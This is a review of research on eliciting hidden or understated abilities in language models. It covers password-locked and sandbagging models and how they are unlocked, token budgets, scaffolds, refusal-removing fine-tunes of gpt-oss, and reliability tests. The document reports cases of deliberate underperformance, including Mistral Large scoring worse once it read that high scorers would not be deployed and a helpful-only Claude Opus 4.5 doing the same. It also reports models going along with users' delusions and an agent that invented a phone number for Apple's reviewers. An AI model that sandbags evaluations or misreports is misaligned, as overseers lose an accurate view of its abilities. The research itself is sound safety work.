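One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program or solve science problems, but it can bring back these abilities in a model trained to hide them. This is possible because fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place and changes only when the model uses it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) call this change a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*.

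One study tested this in small transformers that could count letters in a string. The researchers fine-tuned a model to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. After this training, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when the researchers used a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each step, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. A simple classifier could also predict the number of *a*s from the model's activations.

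The researchers found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They trained one model to write stories with plot twists and then to avoid them, until only 12% of its stories had one. A comparison model that had never learned to write twists also started at 12%. They then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 56% of the first model's stories and 31% of the other's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The first model relearned quickly because some effect of its earlier training on twists remained.

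Jain and colleagues also found that higher learning rates could change the underlying ability more, so not every fine-tune is this shallow. But a password lock almost has to be shallow, because its training rewards good answers when the password is present. The training must therefore keep the ability intact and can add only a rule for when to use it. A demonstration of a good answer without the password contradicts that rule. Changing the rule takes much less information than teaching the ability, which fits the earlier finding that a few hundred bytes can unlock most of a model's performance on some tasks.

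### The case against artificial locks

The same explanation is the main reason to doubt that these results apply more widely. If a brief fine-tune changes a model only shallowly, another brief fine-tune should easily undo the change. Underperformance that develops over a long training run might be harder to remove. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the locked model, when given the password, imitated a model that had been specially trained for the task. This may also have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover.

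They tested part of this objection with an 18-million-parameter model that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. One version learned the task first and was then locked by fine-tuning. Another had the lock in its training data from the start. The second version needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but still only a small number. This suggests that a lock present from the start of training is harder to remove but not fundamentally different, at least in a very small model on an artificial task.

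Two studies from 2026 tested models that had learned to hide an ability without imitating bad answers. In the first, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that it was being evaluated. They used no fixed password and tested the model with wording it had not seen in training. It scored 85% on ordinary questions and 4% on questions that looked like an evaluation. Their edit to the model's activations closed 99% of that gap, with similar results in two other models. In a version that wrote free-form answers, though, the edit failed in three of four usable runs unless it also damaged the text.

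Whether the edit works also depends on how the model was made to underperform. A direction calculated from a model prompted to fail recovered almost none of the hidden ability in a model fine-tuned to fail. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model is underperforming could therefore easily use the wrong direction.

The second study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* by Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), compared four ways of making three models underperform: a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit-breaking. They propose that early layers record that the model should answer badly, and a later layer uses this record when choosing an answer. Changing the record between those layers should therefore restore the correct answer. With the first three methods, editing a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery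 was 96%. No single-layer edit worked in the circuit-broken models, where many layers change the activations. Those models recovered when the researchers inserted the attention data that the password would have produced, but this is close to giving them the password.

These experiments make it less likely that the results depend on one way of locking an ability. But they mostly used multiple-choice questions, and they tested activation edits that need examples of the model answering honestly. The researchers also deliberately made every model underperform, so none had developed the behaviour by itself.

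Tice and colleagues tested the closest case to natural underperformance. They told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on GSM8K problems, but the files it read beforehand included a note that a model that did too well would not be deployed. Its score dropped, although nobody had trained it to hide anything or told it to fail. With noise added to the weights, its best score was 1.5 times its score without noise, which they report was a full recovery. With a note that a model that did badly would not be deployed, the ratio was 1.08.

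This is one measurement on part of one test, and the researchers had written the note that created the incentive. Still, it shows that elicitation can work on underperformance that nobody trained into the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues found the same for models that had only been told to fail. LoRA fine-tuning on a few correct answers raised Llama 3.3 70B's average MMLU score from 16.5% to 74.5%, although the result varied by about 12 points between runs. No one yet knows whether a few demonstrations would work as well on a habit that a model acquired by itself over a long training run.

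## How test conditions change the measured ability of frontier models

A test can understate a model's ability, even when the model isn't underperforming on purpose, by cutting it off too early, giving it poor tools or allowing it only one attempt. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. The default for a deployed frontier model therefore includes a token budget, a number of attempts and a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and memory).

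*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) groups the ways of improving a trained model into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several solutions, and generating new training data. Recent work has measured several of these on frontier models, and the gains depend heavily on the task.

### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the broadest test of token budgets. It covers three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, all run with the same simple scaffold. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended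 if a judge model found that the tested model kept submitting the same answer.

The five main benchmarks cover research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), command-line tasks (TerminalBench), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical advice (HealthBench). The table compares the top of each benchmark's usual budget range with the budget in this study. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some budgets grew much more than others.

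| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading, because the study tested a budget only about 1.4 times the usual one and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, the budget grew 625-fold, but every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

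McFadyen and colleagues also reused the institute's earlier results on 71 hacking puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. All ten models tested on the puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high one.

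A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. A different scaffold might have got the model to try something new.

### Why newer models gained more

McFadyen and colleagues considered three explanations for the newer models' higher scores. A newer model might solve tasks that older ones can't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeded in at least two independent runs.

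Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five main ones and the hacking puzzles). On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles, the gains were mostly on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their ability more consistently, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four benchmarks, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

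The newer models improved mainly by making better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the token budget grew. A test that stopped every model at 1 million tokens would therefore tend to understate the newer models' ability most, and make progress between generations look smaller than it was.

### Gains that need someone to check the answer

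In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and the run ended after a correct one. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

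Even without feedback, part of the gain came from how the runs were scored. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, so a model that replaced a right answer with a wrong one still got credit. When they scored one submission per run, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that found a correct repair kept it. This is the clearest case of a model improving its answer by itself, perhaps because it could run the code to check the repair.

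Telling a model whether it is right is realistic when a program can run its code or check its proof. It's much less realistic for expert questions, because a user who could mark every attempt would rarely need to ask. The larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a poor guide to what users asking such questions would get.

Measured ability also depends on whether a model gets one long attempt or several shorter parallel ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's full budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Compared with one long run, this raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added less than 3 points. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs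 than with one long one.

In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. Their figure relies on an extreme version of choosing the best answer. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and estimated the accuracy of a system that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. This system would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark. The reduction would reach 82% if the system could also collect several answers and keep a correct one whenever there was one.

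The second estimate assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Like pass@k, it is of little use to someone who can't check the answers.

The percentages also measure reductions in errors, so a small gain in accuracy looks large when a model already makes few errors. On one C++ programming test, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, and errors fell by 86%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, accuracy rose by about twice as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fell by only 14%. Averaged over all 16 benchmarks, choosing the best model for each question raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is a useful gain but a much smaller one than readers might infer from "54%".

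Fowler and colleagues correct for a form of luck that inflates such estimates. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each tries it ten times, the best of them will usually get at least eight right. Picking the top scorer would therefore make the system look far better than 50%, even though all the models are equally good.

### Three scaffolds on the same tasks

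*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using a tool. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor that carries out the plan and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a full plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The same model plays every role within a run. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, three times with each scaffold.

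The largest difference between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This excludes attempts interrupted by a software defect, which mostly affected the two scaffolds with separate planning. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. If the interrupted attempts were harder than average, the true difference is between 14 and 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference on the same questions was only 6 points.

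Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. This was roughly true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. The scaffold that suited one developer's models didn't always suit another's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold, and that combination of model and scaffold was also the cheapest in the study.

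Some of the measured difference is not due to the scaffolds. ReAct used a different web tool, so comparisons with it also reflect the difference in tools. The gap between the best and worst of three scores is never negative, so chance alone would produce some gap even if the scaffolds were equally good. Starace also switched reasoning off in every model to save money, so the results are a weaker guide to models that normally reason at length.

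Small losses from several settings can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would keep only $0.95^9$, or 63%, of its performance. This assumes the settings act independently, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that in practice one setting can make up for another.

### From safety margins to lower bounds

Evaluators rarely have time to tune a scaffold for every model, so some allow for ability they may have missed. In March 2024, the independent evaluator METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating the ability a model could plausibly reach if someone improved it after training, rather than its current score. Evaluators would tune their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. METR also suggested adding a safety margin for later improvements, including those by people who had stolen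 a model's weights.

To estimate how far tests might understate a model's ability, METR (2024) ran agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training had raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that when a developer has already trained a model well, more work on prompts and tools may add fairly little to its measured ability. But the study covered only modest efforts on models that are now several generations old.

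METR now publishes time horizons for models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take humans. According to Starace, METR's 2026 paper on the method treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. The team spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest, so part of the difference between models could come from unequal tuning.

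By 2026, METR was also running short of difficult tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Better elicitation can't fix this, because a test no longer puts a useful upper limit on a model's ability once the model solves some of the hardest tasks.

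### Fine-tuning a model before release

Refusals can hide a model's ability as completely as a bad scaffold can. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long questions about biological threats, the model refused and scored about 0%. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The default score accurately measured what the model would do when asked, but it was almost no guide to what someone could get from the model by modifying its weights.

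OpenAI ran this test because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

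The biology version was trained to search the web while it reasoned. Its training used existing biology questions and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a browser. Using extra computation to take a majority vote over many answers added nothing. The model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though it had been trained to do this.

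After the model was trained on 264 hacking puzzles, its gain on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. No version made progress in the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained version did not try the browser in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts each added at most four points.

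Fine-tuning therefore raised measured ability a lot where the model refused by default, but only a little where it was already attempting the task. The second result fits METR's experience in 2024, since gpt-oss had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before anyone tried to improve it. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have missed some ability because their training sets were small and their scaffolds were simple.

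OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to release the model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at that level could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI released the original model but not the fine-tuned versions.

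Training a model not to refuse requests can have side effects that matter for such tests. In 2026, researchers examined five "helpful-only" models, which developers or outsiders had altered to comply with every request. Some were broadly misaligned, and most went along with users' delusions. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on arithmetic more often than the ordinary version when told to pursue a goal that a high score would endanger.

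The last two faults would make dangerous-capability tests underestimate what a model can do, which is the error that helpful-only models are supposed to prevent. The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models on examples of compliance and saw many of the same problems. Control runs on the same amount of harmless data did not make the models egregiously misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Training the models on a consistent description of a helpful-only character reduced most of the problems, but the models still agreed with delusions as much as before. One version of this training also made the models deliberately underperform more often.

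### Right once and right every time

These methods are all meant to find the best a model can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how dependably models do easy things. It has 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as one that asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if all four answers were right.

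If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, the chance of $k$ correct answers out of $k$ is

$$p^k.$$

With $p = 0.965$ and $k = 4$, this is 87%, while pass@4 is above 99.99%. The drop from about 97% to 86% is therefore roughly what occasional random slips would produce, even if there were no set of easy tasks that these models can never do. All five models got at least one answer right in every family. But slips add up over a longer job. At the same rate, a model would complete 20 steps in a row without an error only 49% of the time.

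Smaller models had much larger gaps between getting at least one answer right and getting all four right. The least reliable model got at least one right in nearly every family, but all four in only 18.6% of them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most reliable, at 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam around models' weak spots, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, since more tokens can't easily make up for misreading an image.

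Which score matters depends on the consequences of failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating beyond their data, that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but would probably be caught after far fewer on a live network. A company that lets a model handle customers' orders unsupervised can tolerate hardly any failures, so the all-correct score is the relevant one for that company.

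Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that best-case tests can serve as an early warning, since an ability that appears only under favourable conditions may soon become common. They had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one avoidable intervention by a person after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run shows that an agent could do the job in 2026, but one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%.
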